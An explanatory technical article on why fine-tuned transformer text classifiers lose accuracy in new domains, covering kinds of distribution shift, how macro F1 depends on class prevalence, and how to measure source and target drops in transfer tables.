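# Why fine-tuned transformer classifiers score lower in new domains

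## How text classifiers are fine-tuned and what a change of domain means

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "normal" for a website comment. Since the release of BERT in 2018, the usual way to build one has been to take a transformer (a type of neural network) already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are three common starting points.

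Fine-tuned classifiers tend to score well on new texts from the corpus, or collection of labelled texts, that supplied their training examples. They usually score lower on a corpus from another website, period or set of topics, even when the list of labels is the same. Researchers mostly measure the difference in macro F1, which averages how well a classifier identifies each class. The score may drop because the classes are rarer or more common in the new corpus, or because its annotators followed different rules. The training corpus may also have been small or lopsided, or contained many words that were associated with a label only in that corpus. The choice of pretrained model also matters. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, rescaling a classifier's probabilities can correct for changed class frequencies, but not for differences in how annotators define "toxic".

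### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a classifier with two classes, normal and toxic, receives the comment "Stop deleting my edits, you clown". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the following procedure. A tokenizer splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds an extra token at the front that doesn't represent a word. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the comment.

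The vectors pass through the encoder, a stack of transformer layers (12 in the smaller BERT model, 24 in the larger). Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from all the tokens before and after it, so the vector for "clown" comes to depend on the "you" before it. After the last layer, the vector of the extra front token serves as a summary of the whole comment. In the smaller model, this summary vector, *c*, has 768 numbers.

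Nothing so far has anything to do with toxicity. For that, fine-tuning adds a classification layer: a table of weights *W* with one row per class, which makes 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights next to the 110 million in the rest of the model. Multiplying *W* by *c* gives one score *s* per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(class k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

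If the scores are 0.4 for normal and 1.6 for toxic, the probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77, and the classifier outputs "toxic".

During training, a loss function compares these probabilities with the annotators' label. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −Σ y_k log p(class k), where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. If the annotators called the comment toxic, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If they called it normal, the loss is 1.46. The label can also be a fraction. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected at least ten judgments on each of about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. If seven of ten people considered a comment an attack, its label could be 0.7 attack and 0.3 not. Their classifiers, which were simpler than transformers, predicted the majority verdict slightly better when trained on these fractions than when trained on the verdict itself.

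The last step is to update the weights. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues updated the weights after each batch of 32 texts and went through the training examples three times. Fine-tuning changes all 110 million weights, not only the 1,536 new ones, so the encoder also adapts to the corpus that supplies the examples.

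### How BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet differ

The three models are all transformers of similar size, and the main differences lie in their pretraining.

BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by predicting hidden words. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol. Because that symbol never appears in fine-tuning and the model should not depend on it, the procedure swaps a tenth of the picked tokens for random words and leaves another tenth unchanged. A random swap might turn "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple", with "hairy" as the right answer. In a second task, next-sentence prediction, BERT predicted whether one passage followed another in the original text.

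RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture and masked-word task. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained too little. They dropped next-sentence prediction, drew a new random mask each time they reused a text, and trained on about sixteen times as many sequences in total. They also used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, adding news articles, web pages shared by Reddit users, and story-like web text. This made the pretraining text both larger and more varied, and they did not separate the effects of size and variety.

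*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) replaces the masked-word task because BERT predicts each hidden word independently of the others. If "New" and "York" are hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts both from "is a city" alone. XLNet predicts one token at a time in a random order, so it might predict "New" from "is a city" and then "York" from "New" and "is a city". The words keep their places in the sentence. Over many random orders, the model learns to use context from both sides of each token, without needing a mask symbol. The full model was pretrained on about 33 billion tokens of text, which also included news and web pages. Both later models outscored BERT on the standard benchmarks of 2019, but this is weak evidence about how they compare in a new domain.

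### Why these classifiers are still in use

A large language model can label text from a written instruction, with no training on the task. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested how often that is enough by replacing the predictors in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every answer to a question. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method was trained on the task's own labels. The sample deliberately favours hard cases, so these shares are weak evidence about classification tasks in general.

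On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev scored lower, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the shortfall mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech corpus, for example, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. A classifier can learn such a convention from labelled examples, but so can other models. With 500 training labels, a fine-tuned BERT-type encoder closed a median 59% of the gap between the bare prompt and the published method, while light fine-tuning of an open language model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%.

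The smaller models are clearly cheaper to run. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) tested both kinds of model on short extracts from film reviews. BERT reached a macro F1 of 94.4 and cost $7.79 per million texts to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only a prompt, reached 91.8 and cost $326.67. On full-length reviews Claude scored higher, at 96.5 against 94.8 for RoBERTa, the best encoder. Those prices date from January 2026, and the gap has since narrowed. Jev's median cost in the later study works out at $50 per million items.

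Valdes Gonzalez tested every encoder on text from the corpus it was trained on, which is where encoders do best. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuned models with language models given a few labelled examples in the prompt, over more than 14,000 changes of domain. The fine-tuned models did better within a domain, but the language models often outperformed them across domains.

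### What a domain is, and why a low loss does not carry over

NLP researchers use "domain" loosely to mean a topic, genre, style or medium, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the word has no agreed definition. They formally define a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over texts x and labels y, which gives the probability that a text drawn from the domain is x and has the label y. The source domain supplies the training examples, and the target domain is where the classifier is tested or used. A change of domain means that the source and target distributions, p_S(x, y) and p_T(x, y), differ.

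Fine-tuning pushes down the average loss over the source examples. In a large corpus this is close to the expected loss on the source, and the expected loss on the target has the same form:

source loss = Σ p_S(x, y) · L(x, y)
target loss = Σ p_T(x, y) · L(x, y)

The source loss and the target loss both average the classifier's loss L over texts and labels, and only the weights differ. Suppose one kind of text makes up a thousandth of the source, and the classifier's average loss is 2 on that kind and 0.1 on everything else. The source loss is then about 0.10, which barely reflects the bad performance on the rare kind. If that kind makes up half of the target, the target loss is 1.05. Texts that never occur in the source don't contribute to the source loss at all, so a low source loss puts no limit on the classifier's loss on them.

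Fine-tuned classifiers rarely fail completely in a new domain, probably because pretraining makes the encoder produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. A rule fitted to one corpus therefore still works to some extent on another, but one has to measure how well.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)
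p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The first factorization describes drawing a text and then its label, and the second describes drawing a label and then a text from that class. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

A toxicity classifier that moves from Wikipedia to Twitter can illustrate all of them. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied this move in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*. Their source corpus contained about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work, each labelled toxic or normal. Most of their target tweets came from the Founta corpus, whose labels include abusive, hateful and normal.

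**Covariate shift** means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not. Any given comment would get the same label on either site, but the mix of comments is different. It is the kind that research on generalization most often considers, according to the review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). On Wikipedia, 58% of the normal comments concern the site's own business, such as sources, deletions and page layout, whereas only 21% of the normal tweets fall under the same topics. Imagine a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of normal texts on those topics and 10% of other normal texts. Its rate of false alarms is 4.8% on Wikipedia and 8.1% on Twitter, although it treats every single text exactly as before. (The 21% is itself rough. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fitted their topic model to Wikipedia alone, and it had to file every tweet under one of twenty Wikipedia topics.)

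**Label shift** means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) does not. Toxic and normal texts each look the same in both domains, but the proportion of toxic texts differs. In the Wikipedia corpus, 9.6% of comments are toxic. In the Founta corpus, excluding spam, 37% of tweets are abusive or hateful. Suppose an ambiguous remark is five times as common among toxic texts as among normal ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is toxic is 35% when 9.6% of texts are toxic and 75% when 37% are, so the better guess changes from normal to toxic.

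These prevalences depend heavily on how people collected the corpora. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. Adding comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks raised the share in their labelled corpus to 11.7%. Random samples of tweets contain between 0.1% and 3% abuse, so abuse is also far more common in the Founta corpus than on Twitter. For a classifier trained on the Wikipedia corpus, abuse is therefore more common in the Founta corpus than it was in training, but much rarer in the live stream of tweets. At a prevalence of 3%, the ambiguous remark above has only a 13% probability of being toxic.

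**Concept shift** means that the same text would receive a different label in the two domains. The Wikipedia annotators were instructed to mark a comment as toxic if it was likely to make someone leave the conversation. The Founta definition of abusive language includes strongly rude language that only expresses intense emotion. A tweet in which someone swears about a late train fits the Founta definition but hardly fits the Wikipedia one. Training on more Wikipedia comments labelled under the Wikipedia rule would not help a classifier with such tweets.

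Concept shift is easy to confuse with label shift because p(y|x) changes in both. In the label shift example, p(y|x) for the ambiguous remark rose from 35% to 75% even though the annotation guidelines stayed the same. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving the same text, in the same context, to both teams of annotators. They should agree up to the usual noise if only the prevalence has changed, but they will disagree systematically if the concept has changed.

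The move from Wikipedia to Twitter fits none of the three definitions. Prevalence rises almost fourfold. The texts within each class also change, which rules out pure label shift: Wikipedia's own affairs are the topic of 18% of its toxic comments but only 8% of the abusive tweets. The labelling rules differ too, which rules out pure covariate shift. A single score on the tweets combines the effects of all these changes. To separate them, an experimenter has to remove the changes one at a time, for example by resampling the tweets until 9.6% are toxic. Any drop that remains must then come from something other than prevalence.

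## How macro F1 is computed and why it moves with class frequencies

Macro F1 depends on how often a classifier recognises each class and how common the classes are in the test corpus. A classifier that recognises 90% of the texts in each of two classes scores 0.90 when the classes are equally common and 0.71 when one of them makes up only 5% of the corpus. Part of a drop in macro F1 between domains can therefore come from a change in class frequencies.

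### From a confusion matrix to a score

Suppose a toxicity classifier labels 2,000 comments, of which 100 (5%) are toxic. A confusion matrix lists what it got right and wrong:

| | Actually toxic | Actually normal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted toxic | 90 | 190 |
| Predicted normal | 10 | 1,710 |

Recall is the share of a class's texts that the classifier labels correctly. Here it is 0.90 for both classes (90/100 for toxic and 1,710/1,900 for normal). Precision is the share of the texts given a label that actually belong to that class. The classifier labelled 280 comments toxic, 90 of them correctly, so precision for toxic is 90/280, or 0.321. For normal it is 1,710/1,720, or 0.994.

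The F1 score of a class k is the harmonic mean of its precision P_k and recall R_k, which stays close to the smaller of the two:

F1_k = 2 · P_k · R_k / (P_k + R_k)

This gives 0.474 for toxic and 0.945 for normal. Macro F1 is the plain average over the K classes:

macro F1 = (1/K) · Σ F1_k

In the example, macro F1 is 0.709.

### Two formulas with the same name

Some researchers use "macro F1" for a different calculation, as Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, pointed out. They average precision and recall over the classes first, and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

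F1 of averages = 2 · P̄ · R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

For the comments above, average precision over the two classes is 0.658 and average recall is 0.90, so the F1 of averages is 0.760, while the mean of the class F1 scores is 0.709. Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never the lower of the two scores, and that they agree only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labels all 100 texts of class *a* but only 100 of the 10,100 texts of class *b*, so it is wrong about 98% of the texts. Class *a* has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and class *b* has the reverse. Both classes therefore have an F1 of 0.02, and the mean is also 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of averages is 0.505.

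The formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another example from Opitz and Burst, a classifier that favoured one class more strongly had a higher F1 of averages than its rival (0.55 against 0.50) but a lower mean F1 (0.48 against 0.49). Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the per-class F1 scores. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) describes the F1 of averages as the less common version. However, the organisers of a 2023 competition used it, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) quotes one team, Fang and colleagues, who developed their system without knowing this. From here on, "macro F1" means the average of the per-class scores.

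### Accuracy, weighted F1 and macro recall

Three other metrics often appear next to macro F1. If π_k is the prevalence of class k, they are:

accuracy = Σ π_k · R_k
weighted F1 = Σ π_k · F1_k
macro recall = (1/K) · Σ R_k

Accuracy is usually defined as the share of all texts that are labelled correctly. The formula above is equivalent and shows that accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by prevalence, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out. Macro recall, which many papers call balanced accuracy, is the unweighted average of the same recalls.

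The table shows all four metrics for the toxicity classifier, first with a recall of 0.90 on both classes and then with recalls of 0.80 (toxic) and 0.85 (normal).

| Recall (toxic / normal) | Share toxic | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.90 | 50% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.90 / 0.90 | 5% | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.709 | 0.900 |
| 0.80 / 0.85 | 50% | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
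| 0.80 / 0.85 | 5% | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.629 | 0.825 |

When toxic comments become rare, macro F1 falls by about 0.19 and weighted F1 rises, although the classifier has not changed. Accuracy stays at 0.900 in the first two rows only because the two recalls are equal. In the last two rows, accuracy rises from 0.825 to 0.848 because the class with the higher recall now makes up most of the corpus. Macro recall is the only metric that stays the same in both comparisons. Opitz proves that an additional wrong answer can sometimes raise weighted F1.

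### Prevalence invariance

Opitz calls a metric prevalence-invariant if multiplying the columns of the confusion matrix by any positive numbers leaves its value unchanged. Each column holds the texts of one actual class. Doubling a column makes that class twice as common without changing the proportions of right and wrong answers within it. Recall uses a single column, so the factor cancels out. Precision uses a row, which combines texts from different classes, so the factors don't cancel. Macro recall is therefore prevalence-invariant, but macro F1 is not, because it also depends on precision.

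With two classes, one can write the F1 of the toxic class in terms of the recalls R_toxic and R_normal and the prevalence π of toxic texts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) derives an equivalent expression:

F1_toxic = 2 · R_toxic / [1 + R_toxic + (1 − R_normal) · (1 − π)/π]

Prevalence affects F1_toxic only through the last factor, the number of normal texts per toxic text, which multiplies the false alarm rate. This ratio is 1 in a balanced corpus and 19 when 5% of texts are toxic. In the example, the increase lowers F1_toxic from 1.8/2.0 = 0.90 to 1.8/3.8 = 0.474. The F1 of the normal class rises only from 0.90 to 0.945, so macro F1 falls.

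The effect is just as large in published experiments. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 0.955 on two datasets where 82% and 100% of cases were positive, but fell to 0.183 on a third with 10.5% positives. Bayes' rule had predicted 0.177 from the detector's recall and false alarm rate. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and changed only the class frequencies of the test images, up to a ratio of ten to one. F1 moved by as much as 0.46, while balanced accuracy stayed stable. F1 is calculated from the confusion matrix in the same way for texts.

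Researchers still often choose macro F1 to correct for class imbalance. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of how well language models classify software requirements, prefers it because it "treats all classes equally". Macro F1 does give each class's F1 the same weight in the average, but the F1 of the toxic class still depends on how many normal texts there are. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro F1 was the most common metric. Only about 11% of the papers gave a sensible argument for their choice of metric, and 74% gave no argument or appealed to custom.

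The choice of metric can change which classifier ranks higher. In a 2017 SemEval competition on the sentiment of tweets, two systems tied for first on macro recall, but one of them would have come fourth among the top eight on macro F1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which two classifiers check language model outputs for safety violations on a test set with 8.3% violations. Classifier A found 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other outputs. Classifier B found 57% and passed 92%. B had the higher macro F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A had the higher macro recall (0.81 against 0.75). If half of the test set had been violations, A would also have had the higher macro F1 (0.81 against 0.74).

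Some apparent advantages in F1 only reflect how readily a model predicts the positive class. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), one model beat a baseline by 0.089 in F1 on data where the positive class was more common, but the gain disappeared once the baseline could also choose its decision threshold.

### Splitting a drop between prevalence and recall

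Suppose that half of the source corpus is toxic and 5% of the target corpus is, and that the classifier's recall also falls, from 0.90 on both classes to 0.80 for toxic and 0.85 for normal texts. Macro F1 falls from 0.900 to 0.629. This is a source drop (in-domain score minus cross-domain score) of 0.271. To split it, one can change the prevalence and the recalls one at a time and read the intermediate score from the table of metrics above. The result depends on which changes first:

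| Order of the changes | Prevalence part | Recall part |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, then recall | 0.900 − 0.709 = 0.191 | 0.709 − 0.629 = 0.080 |
| Recall, then prevalence | 0.825 − 0.629 = 0.196 | 0.900 − 0.825 = 0.075 |

The order can matter because the effect of lower recall on F1 depends on the prevalence at the time. When recall on normal texts falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the classifier raises five more false alarms per 100 normal texts. That is also five more per 100 toxic texts in the balanced corpus, but 95 more per 100 toxic texts at 5% prevalence. The F1 of the toxic class therefore falls by more in the imbalanced corpus than in the balanced one (0.130 against 0.079), while the F1 of the normal class falls by less (0.031 against 0.071). These differences largely cancel out in macro F1, so the order makes little difference here.

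The order in which the changes are applied can greatly affect how much of the drop is attributed to each. Suppose instead that recall on toxic texts stays at 0.90 while recall on normal texts falls from 0.99 to 0.90, with the same change in prevalence. The total drop is 0.236. If prevalence changes first, it accounts for 0.018 and recall for 0.218. If recall changes first, prevalence accounts for 0.191 and recall for 0.045. Neither change does much harm on its own, because a 1% false alarm rate is tolerable even when toxic texts are rare, as is a 10% rate when they are common. Most of the drop occurs only when both changes are present, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

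Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, handle the order effect with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. In the example with the smaller order effect, the averages are 0.193 for prevalence and 0.078 for recall. In the other example, they are 0.104 for prevalence and 0.131 for recall. Averaging is convenient when there are many causes, but with only two, reporting both orders is more informative because the difference between them shows how strongly the causes interact.

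Zhang and colleagues also show that the same drop can have different explanations depending on how the data arise. Splitting a drop into prevalence and recall makes most sense when prevalence can change without changing the kinds of text in each class, as in label shift. Under covariate shift, a new mix of topics may change the prevalence and the recalls together, so the split can still be calculated, but prevalence is then not a separate cause. The recall part also combines several causes, since new topics, failed shortcuts and different labelling rules can all lower recall.

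### Per-class recall, reweighting and baselines

The simplest remedy is to report the recall of every class. With two classes, a reader can use the recalls to calculate macro F1 at any prevalence, assuming the recalls stay the same. With three or more classes, the reader needs the full confusion matrix, because precision also depends on which wrong label each misclassified text receives. Opitz notes that precision in one corpus, by contrast, does not reveal recall in another.

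A second remedy is to reweight the confusion matrix so that all classes are equally common, which Opitz calls prevalence calibration. If the corpus has N texts and n_k of them belong to class k, one multiplies the column of class k by

λ_k = N / (K · n_k)

In the target corpus, calibration multiplies the counts for the 100 toxic texts by 10 and those for the 1,900 normal texts by 0.526. At the lower recalls, the classifier's 80 correct and 20 wrong answers on toxic texts become 800 and 200, and its 1,615 correct and 285 wrong answers on normal texts become 850 and 150. Macro F1 rises from 0.629 to 0.825. The remaining gap of 0.075 from the source score of 0.900 is the part of the drop due to lower recall, measured at equal prevalence. After calibration, accuracy also equals macro recall, and weighted F1 equals macro F1.

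*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) gives a formula for any reference prevalence, not only 50%, so one could reweight abusive and normal tweets to match the 9.6% prevalence of toxic comments in the Wikipedia corpus. Reweighting replaces resampling and keeps every tweet. On a set of card transactions with 0.17% fraud, a calibrated metric was very close to the average over 1,000 random subsamples.

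In *ATCAT*, a 2025 paper about a transformer that classifies astronomical objects, Tung used the same idea to compare a test set containing 1,000 objects of each class with a heavily imbalanced one. Weighting each object by the inverse of its class's frequency made the two macro F1 scores comparable. However, reweighting cannot make up for a shortage of examples. If only ten of 2,000 comments are toxic, each toxic comment counts as 100 comments after reweighting, so misclassifying one counts as 100 mistakes.

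Baselines help because even a useless classifier's macro F1 depends on class frequencies. When 5% of texts are toxic, a classifier that labels every text normal has an accuracy of 0.95. Its F1 is 0.974 for the normal class and, by convention, zero for the toxic class, so its macro F1 is 0.487, up from 0.333 in a balanced corpus. The macro F1 of a classifier that flips a coin instead falls from 0.50 in the balanced corpus to 0.373 at 5%. Both classifiers have a macro recall of 0.50 in either corpus.

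The baselines must therefore be calculated on each test corpus. Opitz proves that random guessing on a large corpus with K classes has a macro F1 of at most 1/K, or 0.50 for two classes, and reaches this value only when the guesses match the class frequencies. For binary metrics in general, *The Dutch Draw* (2022) uses the best score among classifiers that label a random share of the texts positive. In the target corpus, the weakened toxicity classifier has an accuracy of 0.848, well below the 0.95 from always answering "normal". Its macro F1 of 0.629 is above the 0.50 from guessing, so it has learned something that would not be visible from accuracy alone.

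### Noise when a class has few test examples

Because every class has the same weight in macro F1, a few texts in a small class can change the score considerably. Takahashi and colleagues give an example with 100 cases in three classes, the smallest of which has seven. The classifier recognises two of those seven, and macro F1 is 0.689. If it had also recognised one that it mistook for the largest class, macro F1 would have been 0.732.

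Takahashi and colleagues derived a formula for the variance of macro F1 that quantifies this noise. It treats the cells of the confusion matrix as random counts and approximates the score by a linear function of them. For the 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.562 to 0.817, and even this may be too narrow. In simulations with one class at 80% and two at 10%, the 95% intervals contained the true macro F1 in 79% of samples of 25 cases, 91% of samples of 100, and 94% of samples of 500. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against such normal approximations when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples.

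*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* models the numbers of true and false positives as independent binomial counts. Consider the toxicity classifier with a recall of 0.90 on both classes and 5% toxic texts. On that assumption, and with a normal approximation, the 95% interval around its macro F1 of 0.709 runs from about 0.69 to 0.73 for a test corpus of 2,000 texts. For 200 texts, only ten of them toxic, it runs from about 0.64 to 0.78. This margin of 0.07 is almost as large as the part of the drop due to recall in the first example, so a corpus of that size could hardly show whether recall had fallen. According to *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023), most studies report F1 without an interval, which leaves readers no way to judge this uncertainty.

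### Whether the target's actual prevalence should count

One objection to prevalence-invariant metrics is that classifiers aren't used on artificially balanced data. A moderator cares about how many of the flagged posts are really abusive, which depends on prevalence. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from a single day and found that on average only 0.7% were hateful. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 on both classes would have a macro recall of 0.90, but at that prevalence about 94 of every 100 tweets it flagged would not be hateful.

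Tonneau and colleagues tested existing hate speech classifiers on these tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all decision thresholds and also depends on prevalence, was 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on academic corpora. The change in prevalence explains only part of the gap. The classifiers also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones, and the random tweets included hatred against groups that the academic corpora rarely cover.

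The objection is therefore right about deciding whether to use a classifier. Godau and colleagues, who recommend caution with F1, agree that prevalence-dependent metrics can better reflect what doctors need. Siblini and colleagues make a similar point about fraud detection, where false alarms waste the time of the people checking them. They advise choosing a realistic reference prevalence rather than defaulting to 50%.

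Macro F1 on an available corpus can still be misleading, because the prevalence of abuse in a test corpus is often far from the prevalence in use, as it is in the Founta corpus of tweets. Macro F1 on that corpus doesn't show how well a classifier would work for a moderator, and it doesn't isolate the classifier's ability to recognise abuse either. To estimate performance for a moderator, it is better to reweight the confusion matrix to the expected prevalence. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 on both classes has a macro F1 of 0.90 on a balanced corpus, but 0.53 when 0.7% of tweets are hateful.

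Even at the right prevalence, macro F1 gives the two classes equal weight, which may not reflect the relative harm of missed abuse and false alarms. Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost, which multiplies the rate of each kind of error by the prevalence of the actual class and by a cost set by the user. If missing a toxic comment is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier with a recall of 0.90 on both classes has an expected cost of 0.05 · 0.10 · 10 + 0.95 · 0.10 · 1 = 0.145 per comment at 5% prevalence. Labelling every comment normal has an expected cost of 0.50.

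## Measuring the drop from one domain to another

Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews scores 90 on new film reviews and 75 on tweets. (Scores from here on are F1 or accuracy multiplied by 100, and differences are in points.) The 15-point drop may mean what the classifier learned from film reviews doesn't work on tweets. Or tweets may be harder to classify, even for a model trained on them. Telling these apart requires a third score, from the same kind of model trained and tested on tweets.

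### The transfer table

A transfer table collects these scores for a set of corpora. The experimenter splits each corpus into training, validation and test texts, fine-tunes one copy of the pretrained model on each training set, and tests every copy on every test set. Each row of the table is for one source corpus, and each column is for one target corpus. With k corpora, this takes k fine-tuning runs and gives k in-domain scores on the diagonal and k(k − 1) cross-domain scores elsewhere.

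Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, built such a table for four English sentiment corpora. Each supplied 10,000 training texts and had balanced classes. These are the F1 scores for BERT, averaged over eight random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts):

| Trained on | Film reviews | Product reviews | Hotel reviews | Tweets |
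|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | **91.3** | 91.3 | 84.1 | 69.0 |
| Product reviews | 88.2 | **93.8** | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 73.0 | 83.6 | **96.3** | 68.6 |
| Tweets | 76.0 | 82.1 | 89.5 | **82.6** |

Each row shows one classifier's scores across domains, and each column compares training corpora on one target domain. The in-domain score is the highest in every column, so the best training corpus for each target is the one from the same domain. But the in-domain score isn't always the highest in its row. The model trained on tweets scores 82.6 on new tweets and 89.5 on hotel reviews.

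### Source drop and target drop

If S→T stands for the score of a model trained on S and tested on T, the two drops are:

source drop = (S→S) − (S→T)
target drop = (T→T) − (S→T)

Calderon and colleagues illustrate them with a model that scores 90 when trained and tested on domain A, and 75 when trained on A and tested on B. A model trained and tested on B scores 80. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15, and the target drop is 80 − 75 = 5. Subtracting one from the other cancels the cross-domain score:

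source drop − target drop = (S→S) − (T→T)

This in-domain difference is 10 points here. Each model stays in its own domain, so no transfer is involved, and a positive value suggests that the target is harder. Moving the classifier from A to B would lower its score by 15 points, but training on labelled texts from B would recover only 5 of them.

Class frequencies also affect the two drops differently. The source drop compares scores on two test corpora, so if their class frequencies differ, macro F1 can change even when the recall for every class stays the same. The target drop compares two models on one test corpus, so the class frequencies are the same for both.

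BERT scores lower on tweets mainly because tweets are hard even for a model trained on them. In the BERT table, the source drop averages 24.0 for the three moves to tweets and 0.1 for the three moves away from them, but the target drop is nearly equal in the two directions, averaging 12.7 and 11.3. Harkare and colleagues describe transfer to tweets as difficult and transfer from tweets as relatively easy, which fits BERT's source drops but not its target drops. For RoBERTa, some of the difference between directions is real, as the target drop averages 17.5 into tweets and 8.8 out of them.

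Over a complete table, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because both use every in-domain score as the reference equally often. BERT's scores average 91.0 in-domain and 80.6 cross-domain, so both drops average 10.4. The two averages no longer match if an experimenter reports only some of the moves, such as those to tweets.

Measuring the drop also requires keeping its sign. Harkare and colleagues report the absolute value of the source drop, which counts a gain as a loss. Their average gap for BERT on hotel reviews is 5.9 points. With the signs kept, the average source drop is 1.3 points, because the model trained on tweets gained 6.9 points on hotel reviews.

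### What the signs of the two drops mean

Calderon and colleagues extend their example with a harder domain C, whose in-domain score is 70. The three domains can then produce every combination of signs:

| Move | Cross-domain score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 85 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 85 | −15 | −5 |

When both drops are positive, the classifier does worse in the target domain than in its source domain, and training on the target would have helped. For example, BERT has a source drop of 22.3 and a target drop of 13.6 when it moves from film reviews to tweets.

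A positive source drop with a negative target drop means that the model scored lower in the target domain than in the source domain, but a model trained on the target domain would have scored even lower there. Calderon and colleagues explain this with mathematics exercises. A model trained on school exercises can solve the easy problems in a graduate textbook, while one trained on the textbook may fail to learn even the basics because the material is too hard.

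In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) report scores that fit this pattern. They fine-tuned OPT-2.7B, a language model, on 64 examples of language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on SNLI, a corpus based on image captions, gave 87.5 on SNLI and 71.8 on MNLI, a more varied corpus. Training on MNLI gave only 67.2 on MNLI. The source drop is 15.7 and the target drop is −4.6. With 128 examples, the target drop was +3.0. The change of sign may mean that MNLI is hard to learn from a few examples, but it could also be noise, because the scores varied by several points over only three runs.

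A positive target drop is easy to miss when the source drop is negative. The BERT model trained on tweets scores 6.9 points higher on hotel reviews than on tweets, so its user would see no problem, but a model trained on hotel reviews would score another 6.8 points higher.

If both drops are negative, the classifier scores higher in the new domain than in its own, and higher than a model trained in the new domain. Calderon and colleagues found this mostly with prompted language models, for which the "source" is the domain of a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 averaged 92.9 on sentiment with examples from another domain and 92.1 with examples from the same one. The choice of examples probably made little difference, and the sign of the drops was probably due to chance.

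Chance alone would often produce each of these patterns. If the domain had no effect, the three scores would be in random order, and the cross-domain score would be lowest a third of the time. For fine-tuned models, Calderon and colleagues found that both drops were positive in more than half of the moves in most tasks.

### Results from over 14,000 changes of domain

Calderon and colleagues covered seven tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model chooses one label for a text, and in language inference, it chooses one for a pair of sentences. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, it marks the words that name a feature of a product or service and labels the opinion about each. The other four tasks were answering questions and generating questions, summaries and titles. Each task had five or six domains that differed mainly in topic.

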